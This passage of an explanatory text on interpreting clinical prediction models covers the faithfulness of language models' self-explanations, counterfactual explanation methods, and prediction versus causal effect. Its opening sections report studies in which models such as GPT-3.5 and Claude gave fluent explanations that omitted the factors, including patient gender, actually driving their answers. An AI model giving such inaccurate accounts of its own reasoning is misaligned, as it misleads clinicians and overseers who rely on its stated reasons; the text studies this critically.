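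In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills, traits and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time.

To measure this mismatch, Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each concept in a question, such as a patient's vital signs:

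- **Causal effect.** This is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes. If P is the distribution of answers to the original question and P′ the distribution after the change, the effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P′ × ln(P′/P), averaged over the alternative versions. It is zero if the answers don't shift at all.
- **Explanation-implied effect.** This is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as having influenced the answer.

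Faithfulness is the correlation, across a question's concepts, between each concept's effect and how often the explanations mention it. A score of 1 means the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effect, and a score of 0 means there is no linear relationship.

The medical experiment used 30 patient cases from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, and collected 50 responses to each version of a question. A second language model edited the questions by removing findings instead of altering them, because it is hard to say how much a small change in a heart measurement, for example, should matter. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. None came close to 1, but the ranking is uncertain because the margins of error are wide with so few questions (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude).

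One question asked for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, had low blood pressure and was refusing food because she thought she was fat. Her mental status on arrival, which the case gives as alert and oriented, was the concept that most affected Claude's answer. Claude's explanations never mentioned it but always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect, so a doctor who checked those explanations would miss the concept that mattered most to the answer.

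### Why a fluent reason can be wrong

A language model produces its reasons the same way it produces its answer, by generating likely text. Its training text includes many explanations by people, so it can cite the findings that usually accompany a diagnosis, whether or not they affected its own answer.

Asking for the reasons first (chain-of-thought) doesn't guarantee a match either. The model can still draw on the whole case when it writes the answer, so it can bypass that reasoning. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested this on 100 MedQA questions by blanking out one reasoning step at a time and rerunning the model. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), only about 10% of the steps changed the answer when removed, and removing a step improved the answer about as often as it made it worse.

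The review cautions that a step can make no difference because other steps repeat its content. Similarly, if a case contains three clear signs of pneumonia, removing any one of them may leave the diagnosis unchanged, even though the model used all three. Removing one of an experienced doctor's reasons might well leave the doctor's diagnosis unchanged too.

A yes-or-no measure of change also misses real effects. Lowering Patient B's BUN from 60 to 40 reduces the predicted risk from 18.2% to 10.9%, but the hospital still admits the patient. If we looked only at the decision, we would conclude that BUN didn't matter. Matton and colleagues avoid this by measuring shifts in the whole distribution of answers, although they acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated.

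### Six models and 150 questions

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six language models on 150 MedQA questions. For each question, a model gave an answer and cited five clinical concepts. The researchers then removed each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer.

In one case, GPT-4o mini diagnosed a newborn with DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. The model had cited the baby's small jaw and cleft palate, but removing them from the case description didn't change its answer. Removing the heart defect did. The study also counts "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" among the concepts that mattered. These are the model's conclusions and don't appear in the case as printed, so it isn't clear what the researchers removed.

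They also found that removals changed wrong answers more often than correct ones (39.8% against 21.2%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then add plausible reasons. I think random variation between runs is a simpler explanation. Over ten runs of the same question with nothing removed, a model's answers agreed about 88% of the time on average, and only 73% of the time for OpenBioLLM, a small medical model. If models are less consistent on the questions they get wrong, a second run of those questions is more likely to produce a new answer, with or without a removal. The score doesn't subtract these chance changes, which could account for nearly all of OpenBioLLM's 28%.

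The 23.3% is a rough measure of how many cited concepts mattered. Chance changes in the answer make it too high, while overlapping findings make it too low. Still, it shows that doctors shouldn't assume that removing a cited finding would change the answer.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026), the same three researchers asked the six models to write what-if cases themselves. Each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a chosen wrong option correct, then answer the new version. For a question about the dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a 50 kg man, MedGemma changed his weight to 100 kg, which correctly doubled the dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units.

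Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. In 385 of the failures, the change was too weak or irrelevant to produce the new answer. For example, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman, and its answer stayed the same. In another 175, the model changed too much of the case. Accuracy on the original questions was a poor predictor of whether a model would produce valid changes. DeepSeek's model answered 81.6% of the questions correctly but produced valid changes only 10.0% of the time, while MedGemma answered 87.1% correctly and produced valid changes 63.3% of the time.

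These success rates may be unfairly low because the target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, and for some questions no small change could make that option right. Language models also judged whether the changes were realistic, and no clinician checked their judgments.

Other studies suggest that this ability varies. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which isn't specific to medicine, reports that each doubling of a model's size went with a 12-point rise in how often its own edits changed its prediction. *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models* found that, on HIV treatment, models were less consistent on counterfactual questions than on questions about associations. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) found that faithfulness depended on the model, the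 task and the type of explanation, and concluded that people shouldn't trust such explanations in general. Results from GPT-4o mini and small open models therefore may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026, which need their own tests.

### Adding race and sex to a case

Purkayastha and colleagues also added a sentence to the start of each case that described the patient as male or female and as White, Black or Hispanic. The answer changed in 1,097 (20.3%) of 5,400 comparisons with the unaltered case. This sounds like strong evidence of bias, because the clinical findings hadn't changed.

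One weakness of the comparison is that answers can change by chance. In the study by Bolla and colleagues, which used the same six models and apparently the same questions, about 12% of answers varied without any edit, so more than half of the 20.3% could be ordinary variation.

The editing also introduced errors. When the program didn't find an age in the expected place, it made the patient 45, which produced an opening like "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". MedGemma changed its answer to that case, but the sentence makes no sense, so we can't tell whether race, sex or the garbled wording was responsible. Changing a patient's BUN to a value that doesn't fit their creatinine creates a similarly implausible case.

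The study's figures for individual models range from 16.0% for MedGemma to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM. These average 36%, while the overall figure is 20.3%, so the two can't be based on the same comparisons. The individual figures may be the share of questions on which at least one of the six descriptions changed the model's answer.

An automated judge also flagged 3,128 possible stereotypes in the explanations and put 1,932 of them in the category "other". Purkayastha and colleagues present the exercise as a way to find cases for clinicians to review, which is a reasonable use. To measure bias, they would need coherent edits and repeated runs of both versions.

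### Using what-if questions to reach the diagnosis

In all of these studies, the researchers ask what-if questions after the model has answered. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes these questions part of the diagnosis. Several copies of a language model act as specialists, edit findings in the case, and measure how far each edit shifts the probability of a diagnosis, a shift called the Counterfactual Probability Gap. The specialists use this gap to challenge each other's diagnoses, and another copy makes the final decision.

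The method had the highest average accuracy across three sets of cases with each of the seven models tested. The gains over simple chain-of-thought varied a lot, with the paper reporting 13.2% for one small general model and 2.2% for a small medical one. Two physicians also judged the reasoning to be more coherent and to contain fewer factual errors, but both co-wrote the paper. Reasoning that reads better may still not reflect how the model reached its prediction, so the measured shifts in the prediction are more informative to a doctor than the discussion built on them.

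## Which changes would lead to another prediction?

A doctor can ask what the model would predict if a patient's BUN were 60, but she has to choose that value herself. With a counterfactual explanation, she instead chooses a prediction, and a program searches for covariate values that would produce it, usually as close as possible to the patient's real ones.

We can find counterfactuals for the invented model by hand. Patient A's log-odds are −2.9 and the admission threshold is about −2.2, so the patient is 0.7 short of admission. Changing one covariate at a time gives three answers:

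| Change to Patient A | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 10.9% | admitted |
| BUN of 64 instead of 40 | 10.2% | admitted |
| Age of 85 instead of 70 | 10.4% | admitted |

Patient B is 0.7 over the threshold. The hospital would send this patient home if BUN were 36 instead of 60 (9.8%), or if BUN stayed at 60 and the patient had asthma (9.1%).

The same arithmetic answers the "how to still be this" question. If nothing else changes, Patient A stays below the threshold up to a BUN of 63 (9.9%). This is probably the more useful way to put it for this patient, because a doctor may well want to know how much worse the kidneys could get before the recommendation changed at 64. If BUN rose by 10 a day, the recommendation would change on the third day.

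### The formula and the search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals for people affected by automated decisions, such as rejected loan applicants. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, without anyone having to describe the inside of the model. To find a counterfactual x′ for a person x, they solve:

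arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ is the prediction we want, and d measures the distance between two sets of covariate values. The first term is a penalty for missing the target and the second is a penalty for moving away from the real person. The number λ sets how much missing the target matters. The search goes like this:

1. The program starts from random covariate values.
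2. It adjusts them in small steps that reduce the total, using the same kind of algorithm that trains neural networks.
3. It increases λ and continues until the prediction is close enough to the target.
4. It repeats the search from other random starting points, because a search can get stuck where every small step makes the total worse. It keeps the best result.

Suppose we run the search for Patient A on the log-odds scale, let only BUN change, and count every 12 mg/dL as one unit of distance. When λ is 1, the added distance from raising BUN outweighs the benefit of getting closer to the target prediction, so BUN stays at 40. The best BUN is 54 when λ is 5, 61 when it is 20, and 63 when it is 100. As λ grows, the best BUN approaches the exact threshold of 63.4, and the first whole number above that threshold is 64.

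Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that estimated diabetes risk from eight covariates for women of Pima heritage. They looked for changes that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5, keeping every covariate within its range in the training data. One woman would have scored 0.5 if her two-hour insulin level had been 154.3. For another, both glucose and insulin had to change.

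A program can check a counterfactual by running the model on it. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, count this as an advantage over LIME, which only approximates the model. So a counterfactual easily passes the first test, which is whether an explanation is true of the model.

But a counterfactual can leave out what matters most. "The hospital would admit Patient A at a BUN of 64" is correct but doesn't reveal the asthma problem. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about race. A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race is irrelevant.

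They also suggest using counterfactuals to check for errors in a person's data. If a doctor sees that Patient A would be admitted without the asthma diagnosis, she knows the decision depends on that one diagnosis and can check whether it is correct.

### Which patient is nearest?

Patient A's three counterfactuals involve different covariates, so to say which is nearest we have to compare years with milligrams and with a diagnosis. Suppose the standard deviation among the hospital's patients is 15 years for age and 12 mg/dL for BUN. For asthma, which 10% of them have, it is 0.3. The table gives the size of each change on three scales:

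| Change | Raw units, BUN in mg/dL | Raw units, BUN in mmol/litre | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| BUN of 64 | 24 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Age of 85 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |

Removing asthma is the smallest change in raw units but the largest in standard deviations, where ageing 15 years is the smallest. If we rule out changes to asthma, which of the other two is smaller in raw units depends on how the laboratory reports BUN. Ageing to 85 is the smaller change if it reports in mg/dL, and changing BUN to 64 is smaller if it reports in mmol/litre.

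Wachter and colleagues recommend this distance as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of covariate k, which is the median of people's distances from the covariate's median. Extreme values affect it less than they affect the standard deviation. Dividing by the MAD doesn't work for asthma, because most patients don't have asthma and the MAD is therefore 0. Mothilal and colleagues count any change in a category as 1, but acknowledge that some categories are much harder to change than others.

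Adding up absolute differences also tends to put the whole change into a few covariates, while adding up squared differences spreads it over more of them. If we measure in standard deviations and keep asthma fixed, absolute differences give Patient A an age of 85 and the same BUN, and squared differences give an age of 82 and a BUN of 44.

These choices made a big difference when Wachter and colleagues explained a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. One student had a previous grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. They asked what would give this student an average prediction:

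| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, raw units | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

A grade average of 8.4 is impossible, since the usual American scale stops at 4. The network also used race, coded as 0 or 1, and the first version of the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search separately with race at 0 and at 1 and keeping the closer result. For Patient A, a search using squared differences in raw units would cause a similar problem, leaving age and BUN almost unchanged and setting asthma to 0.13, when it can only be 0 or 1.

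### What each extra requirement costs

Being near the patient isn't enough to make a counterfactual useful, so researchers add other requirements. These often conflict.

A short list of changes is easier to take in, but it may describe an unrealistic patient. For example, in the version of the invented model that also uses creatinine, Patient A has a creatinine of 2. If only BUN changes, it has to reach 111 before the hospital would admit the patient, and few people with a creatinine of 2 have a BUN that high. A BUN of 64 with a creatinine of 3.2 is a more believable counterfactual, but it changes two covariates instead of one.

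Some covariates should stay fixed or change in only one direction. For instance, a program can forbid any answer that makes the patient younger. Sin and Toutounchian (2025), in *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan*, build such limits into a method that works on any model with two outcomes. The method takes pairs of people who got different predictions and repeatedly halves the line between their covariate values until it finds the point where the prediction changes. It does this for many pairs, discards the points that break the user's rules, and returns the remaining point nearest to the patient. The rules can fix age and sex and limit how far other covariates move. In the paper's example, those covariates must stay within 20% of their original values.

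Strict limits on which covariates can change, and by how much, may rule out every change that would lead to another prediction. For example, if Patient A's age and asthma are fixed and BUN can rise by only 20%, to 48, the risk reaches 6.5% and the patient still goes home.

Holding covariates fixed can also hide a faulty model. No doctor can remove Patient A's asthma, so a program that gives advice should hold it fixed. But then the search can't return "admit if the patient did not have asthma", the one answer that exposes the model's mistake. Mothilal and colleagues found that some of their counterfactuals changed race or gender, and noted that these are useful for finding bias. A hospital that wants both advice and a check on the model would need to run the search twice, once with such covariates fixed and once with them free to change.

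*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) presents a method for checking whether a person has recourse, meaning a change they could actually make to get a different decision. For models that use a weighted sum, the method separates covariates the person can change from immutable ones, then either finds a set of changes that would work or proves that none exists.

The proof works by setting every actionable covariate to its most favourable permitted value and checking whether the decision changes. In the invented model, a 90-year-old without asthma has a predicted risk of 11.0% even at a BUN of 7, around the bottom of the normal range, so the hospital would admit this patient whatever their BUN. When recourse does exist, as it does for Patient B, acting on it may not help the patient.

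### Several answers instead of one

If one answer is impractical, another may not be. Mothilal and colleagues' method, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), searches for k counterfactuals at once, c₁ to cₖ, by minimising:

(1/k) × Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) × Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × det(K)

The first two terms play the same roles as in the earlier formula, except that yloss adds no penalty once an answer is safely past the threshold, because pushing the prediction further would only make the changes bigger. The last term favours variety. K is a table of similarities between the answers, with entries 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), and its determinant, det(K), is larger when the answers differ more.

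With two answers, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + distance)². If DiCE offered BUN 64 and BUN 66 for Patient A, the answers would be 0.17 standard deviations apart and the determinant would be only 0.27. If it offered BUN 64 and age 85 instead, they would be 3 standard deviations apart and the determinant would be 0.94.

When the answers must be varied, the second and third are usually further from the patient than the best one. The user sets λ₁ and λ₂ to control how much further. DiCE also lets users limit the range of each covariate or choose which ones can change. It reduces the number of changes only after the search. Mothilal and colleagues tested it on non-medical data about bail, income and credit.

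Different methods can suggest different changes even for the same patient and model. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, reports that even very similar methods produce clearly different counterfactuals, and that no single method is best. He and his colleagues therefore collect counterfactuals from several methods and drop any that another matches or beats on every measure and clearly beats on at least one. If many remain, they choose the one closest to an imagined counterfactual with the best score on every measure. This is a sensible way to handle conflicting measures, but which counterfactual is closest again depends on how we scale the measures.

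### Tests on medical data

Clinical research on counterfactuals is growing. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) describes the use of counterfactuals with models that predict complications of labour and abnormal blood glucose. Most evaluations of counterfactuals measure three properties that a program can calculate without a doctor: validity (the share that get the target prediction), proximity (how close they are to the patient) and sparsity (how many covariates change).

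Isa, Boukari and Aliyu (2026), in *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, report impressive scores on these measures. They explained a random forest's predictions for 60 patients. Their method groups past patients by the characteristics they share, then moves from the patient's group towards one with the other prediction, changing the covariates that differ. At the end it undoes every change that turns out to be unnecessary. The table compares it with three other methods:

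| Method | Counterfactuals that changed the prediction | Average number of covariates changed |
|---|---|---|
| Isa and colleagues' method | 100% | 2.37 |
| Copy covariates from a similar patient until the prediction changes | 100% | 11.87 |
| Use the nearest real patient with the other prediction | 100% | 55.68 |
| Wachter-style search | 98.3% | 61.62 |

The third row shows what plausibility can cost. A real patient is certainly possible, but differs from the first patient in nearly everything.

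The comparison with Wachter is less informative than it looks, because Isa and colleagues used squared distances, which spread changes over many covariates, and had to approximate the search because a random forest's predictions change in steps. They acknowledge that 61.62 doesn't fairly represent the method's performance on models that change smoothly. Much of their own method's advantage also comes from its final clean-up, and the other methods could have used a similar one. Removing the clean-up raises the average from 2.37 to 5.05, while removing the grouping of patients raises it only to 3.32.

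The study's medical problems are more serious. Isa and colleagues call the predictions "benign" and "malignant", but their data come from a collection of invasive breast cancers. The labels separate lower-risk from higher-risk cancers, using criteria such as spread to the lymph nodes. Those criteria are also among the covariates, so the model may largely be relearning how the labels were defined. Other covariates include whether the patient later died, which is unknown at diagnosis, and many numbers that a neural network extracted from microscope images. A doctor couldn't do much with an explanation that changed two of those numbers, however short it was. Isa and colleagues didn't measure plausibility numerically, and they leave studies with clinicians for future work.

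### Counterfactuals for heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a series of voltages, so changing one value on its own makes little sense. In image recognition, a search for the smallest change can find one that people barely notice but that completely changes the model's answer. Wachter and colleagues concluded that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to be possible as to be close to the original input, and that the method wasn't yet reliable for images.

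In *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025) try to keep ECG counterfactuals realistic by building them from real recordings. Their program uses SHAP to find the influential parts of a trace and picks a typical recording for each diagnosis. It lines up the heartbeats in these recordings with the patient's, then replaces as little of the patient's trace as it can.

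Overall, 81.3% of the counterfactuals got the target diagnosis, but they mostly failed for hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The rate there was only 13.2%, compared with 98.9% for heart attacks. The counterfactuals also changed 78% of the signal, which is a lot for a doctor to compare.

A counterfactual trace could change the model's diagnosis and still show a heartbeat that no heart would produce. Mozolewski and colleagues list validity, sparsity, stability and margin as their measures, but none of these measures whether a cardiologist would accept the trace. Using real recordings helps, but joining parts of two people's traces could still create an impossible one.

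Mozolewski and colleagues showed the explanations to three cardiology experts, whose first impressions were that the displays were readable and clear. They also cite two other studies. In one, by Tanyel and colleagues, two cardiologists checked ECG counterfactuals made with DiCE. In the other, Röber and colleagues interviewed clinicians, who were more sceptical. These clinicians thought counterfactuals could offer deeper insight, but worried that the counterfactuals might be causally inconsistent, or irrelevant because they describe hypothetical patients.

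### Small errors can undo the answer

The nearest counterfactual is usually just past the threshold, so a small difference in a measurement can reverse the decision. Patient B would go home at a BUN of 36, but if the laboratory reported 37, the risk would be 10.1% and the hospital would admit the patient.

Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) measured this fragility in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent*. They ran four methods on 100 recordings from each of several datasets, including ECG200, a small set of single heartbeats. They then added random noise to the counterfactuals that had produced the target prediction. When the noise was 40% as large as the recording's own variation, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from two of the methods still produced that prediction. With three times as much noise, the model still classified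 more than 65% of the corresponding original recordings correctly.

A method that swaps in part of a real recording gave more stable results. But each ECG200 recording has only one channel, so the method replaces the whole recording with somebody else's, and a doctor can't tell from the result which part of the heartbeat mattered to the prediction.

Aiming past the threshold also helps. If we ask for a risk under 8% for Patient B instead of under 10%, BUN has to fall to 28 mg/dL (7.9% risk), and a reading 8 mg/dL higher wouldn't change the decision. The drawback is that BUN has to fall by 32 mg/dL instead of 24.

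Chukwu and colleagues didn't test any of this with users. They argue that methods for medical time series should also follow the order of events. If someone with diabetes eats less carbohydrate now, their glucose readings will be different for hours afterwards, so a counterfactual shouldn't change each reading independently. It should also distinguish what patients can choose to change, such as how much they exercise, from what they can't, such as their ECG.

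### Equally accurate models can disagree

Chukwu and colleagues also describe the problem of model multiplicity, in which several models perform about equally well but respond differently to the same counterfactual. For example, suppose every patient's creatinine is exactly one-twentieth of their BUN, as Patient A's is. The versions of the invented model with and without creatinine then make identical predictions for everyone, so testing on those patients could not distinguish them.

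But if only Patient A's BUN changed, it would have to rise to 64 for the hospital to admit them under the model without creatinine, and to 111 under the model with it. The records contain nobody with a BUN of 111 and a creatinine of 2, so the two models extrapolate differently and the records can't show which is right about such a patient. A hospital that retrained its model could therefore give doctors very different advice even though the model's accuracy hadn't changed.

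The more believable counterfactual, with a BUN of 64 and a creatinine of 3.2, gives a risk of 10.2% in both models. Keeping counterfactuals close to combinations of values that occur in real patients therefore makes them less dependent on which model the hospital chose. Real models with the same overall accuracy can still disagree about real patients, especially those near the threshold. The hospital could run each counterfactual through several equally good models and show only those that change the prediction in all of them, although for some patients there might be none.

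## Would changing the covariate change the patient's outcome?

Patient B has a BUN of 60 and a predicted risk of death of 18.2%. If a program tells the doctor that the risk is 9.8% at a BUN of 36, she could take this in two ways:

- The model would predict a lower risk if BUN were 36.
- Lowering this patient's BUN to 36 would make them less likely to die.

Anyone can use a calculator to check how a lower BUN would change the model's prediction. But even if the model is very accurate, lowering a patient's BUN might not change their outcome, because that depends on why BUN is high and how the doctor lowers it.

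A high BUN can mean that the kidneys are failing, or that the patient is dehydrated. If Patient B is dehydrated, fluids will lower BUN and treat the dehydration. If the kidneys are failing, a low-protein diet might lower BUN because the body would make less waste, but the kidneys would be no better, and extra fluid could do harm. The model gives the same 9.8% in every case because its only information about these conditions is the BUN value.

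### Markers and causes

*Reflection on modern methods* (Arnold, Davies and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model that predicts dangerous blood clots in people with cancer. From 20 candidate covariates, its developers kept only tumour site and the level of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood only after clotting has begun. D-dimer helps predict a clot because it is a marker of one. It doesn't cause the clot, so a drug that only removed D-dimer from the blood would lower the predicted risk without helping the patient.

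A predictive model estimates P(Y | X = x), the probability of outcome Y among patients who have the value x. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to know P(Y | do(X = x)), the probability of Y if someone intervened to set X to x.

Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 patients, that failing kidneys raise both BUN and the risk of death, and that BUN itself is harmless:

| | Patients | Deaths | Risk |
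|---|---|---|---|
| High BUN, failing kidneys | 180 | 54 | 30% |
| High BUN, healthy kidneys | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Low BUN, failing kidneys | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Low BUN, healthy kidneys | 720 | 36 | 5% |

Of the 260 patients with a high BUN, 58 die (22.3%), compared with 42 of the 740 with a low BUN (5.7%). A model that used only BUN would correctly predict a much higher risk for patients with a high BUN. But if the hospital lowered everyone's BUN without treating their kidneys, 100 of the 1,000 patients would still die.

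If K is the state of the kidneys, the two probabilities are:

P(Y | X = x) = Σₖ P(Y | X = x, K = k) × P(K = k | X = x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₖ P(Y | X = x, K = k) × P(K = k)

The two formulas differ only in the last term. For a patient with a high BUN, the first uses the share of high-BUN patients who have failing kidneys, which is 69%. Setting BUN doesn't change anyone's kidneys, so the second uses the share of all patients in the hospital who have failing kidneys, which is 20%. It gives a risk of 10% whether BUN is set high or low.

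Kidney failure is a confounder here because it affects both the covariate and the outcome. The second formula works only because we assumed that kidney failure was the only confounder and that the hospital had measured it. With real patients, a doctor would also have to consider infection, bleeding, heart failure and any confounders that nobody recorded.

### Reading a coefficient as an effect

Medical papers often describe their patients in Table 1 and list the coefficients of a regression in Table 2. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn against reading every number in that second table as the same kind of effect. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke:

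log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

They assume that age and smoking affect the chance of both HIV infection and stroke, and that age also affects smoking. The model includes them as confounders so that β₁ gives the whole effect of HIV. But β₂ gives only part of the effect of smoking, because it compares people with the same HIV status and so leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. Similarly, β₃ leaves out any effect that age has on stroke through smoking and HIV.

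The problem gets worse if something unmeasured, such as poverty, leads people to smoke and causes strokes. β₁ is still correct, because comparing people who smoke the same amount removes poverty's influence on the comparison, but β₂ is wrong as a measure of smoking's effect because it includes some of poverty's effect.

β₃ is wrong too, which is harder to see because poverty has nothing to do with age in this example. Suppose older people are more likely to smoke. A young smoker then has less reason to smoke on account of age, and is more likely to be poor. When the model compares younger and older smokers, it is also comparing poorer and richer ones. Smoking is a "collider" here, a common effect of age and poverty, and adjusting for a collider creates an association between its causes.

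The invented pneumonia model has the same problem. Its coefficient for age, 0.05, compares patients with the same BUN. If ageing raised BUN by 0.5 mg/dL a year and both coefficients were causal, the total effect of ageing one year would be 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.065. BUN's coefficient also depends on which other covariates are in the model. It fell from 0.03 to 0.01 when creatinine was added, although the patients had not changed.

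Each question needs its own set of covariates, so choosing a better set for a single model can't fix this. Arnold and colleagues ask how much chemotherapy raises the risk of a clot. Based on their causal diagram, a model for this question should include tumour size, because it influences both the choice of chemotherapy and the risk of a clot. The model should leave out platelet count, because chemotherapy affects the risk partly by changing platelet count. A model built only to predict clots might well keep platelet count and drop tumour size. Arnold and colleagues advise against even ranking the covariates in a predictive model, because the size and sign of each coefficient depend on all the other covariates.

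Researchers know about the Table 2 fallacy but still commit it, and *Revisiting the Table 2 Fallacy* (Bandoli, Palmsten and colleagues, 2018) describes it as common in published work. A SHAP display resembles a Table 2 for one patient. It lists age, BUN and asthma side by side in the same units, which makes it natural to read them all as effects.

### How an accurate model could cause 150 deaths

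The asthma pattern is a different problem because the doctor is considering changing the care that people with asthma get, not whether Patient A has asthma. The model doesn't include that care as a covariate, but the outcomes it was trained on depend on it.

Suppose 1,000 people with asthma arrive with pneumonia, the hospital treats all of them in intensive care, and 50 die. If it had sent them home, 200 would have died. A model trained on these records predicts a 5% risk for people with asthma:

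| | Model's prediction | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with asthma goes to intensive care, as in the records | 5% | 50 |
| Everyone with asthma goes home, as the model suggests | 5% | 200 |

The prediction is perfectly calibrated on the records, but if the hospital used it to send home every patient with a predicted risk below 10%, that would cause 150 deaths.

So the model was right that 5% of patients with asthma die when the hospital treats them as usual. But the hospital used that figure as their risk of death if it sent them home, P(death | asthma, do(send home)), which was 20%. More records wouldn't help, because even with a million patients the model would still predict 5%, just more precisely. *From algorithms to action* makes this point about outcome prediction generally, and adds that neither more flexible algorithms nor prospective validation solves the problem.

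The hospital would at least be able to notice the change, but only after people had died, when it saw 200 deaths instead of the 50 it expected. The model's ranking would also get worse. Suppose there are 1,000 other patients, whose risk stays at 10%. Before the change, a model that used only asthma status would have an AUC of 0.59. Afterwards its AUC would be 0.40, which is worse than guessing, because the patients it ranked as safer would be dying more often.

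### When the ranking improves and patients die

A harmful model can also get better at ranking patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses as its main example a centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and keeps radiotherapy for the patients who are likely to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the people it was helping.

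With some invented numbers, we can follow what happens to the AUC. There are 100 patients in each group, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours:

| | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival before the model, everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Six-month survival after, only slow-growing treated | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do badly, and using it makes their outcomes worse. Twenty more people die within six months, but the model appears to perform better than before because these deaths fit its prediction.

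Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen. Their setting is deliberately simple:

- The treatment, the outcome and the covariate each have two possible values.
- Before the model, doctors treated everyone or no one.
- Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and this includes one of the two groups but not the other.
- The mix of patients stays the same, and neither outcome is certain in either group.

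If the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, or leaves it unchanged in one of them as in the example, the AUC can't fall after the model comes into use. This is true even if the model ranked patients badly to begin with. Harm is a separate matter. It depends on whether using the model takes a helpful treatment away from a group or gives a group a harmful one.

Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so the old policy and the change in AUC together show whether patients gained or lost:

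| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | harm | benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | benefit | harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | benefit | harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | harm | benefit |

A hospital that withdrew every model whose AUC fell would therefore withdraw some that were saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to find out afterwards whether a hospital that skipped proper testing may have hurt people. They don't recommend it for approving new models.

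The proof doesn't show how often this happens. In simulations, harmful models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The proof also doesn't cover covariates with many values, such as BUN, or hospitals that treat some patients and not others, as hospitals usually do. Nor does it cover the real asthma case, because hospitals were already treating people with asthma differently from everyone else.

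Doctors already use predictions to limit treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to scores for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model for ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body. If doctors deny ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%, they may exclude people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improved enough to save these patients, the hospital would have no way of finding out, because none of them would receive it.

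*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced. This would stop a model from learning from its own effects, but the remaining patients with a poor prediction would be those whom doctors treated anyway, perhaps because they looked unusually strong.

### Would calibration give a warning?

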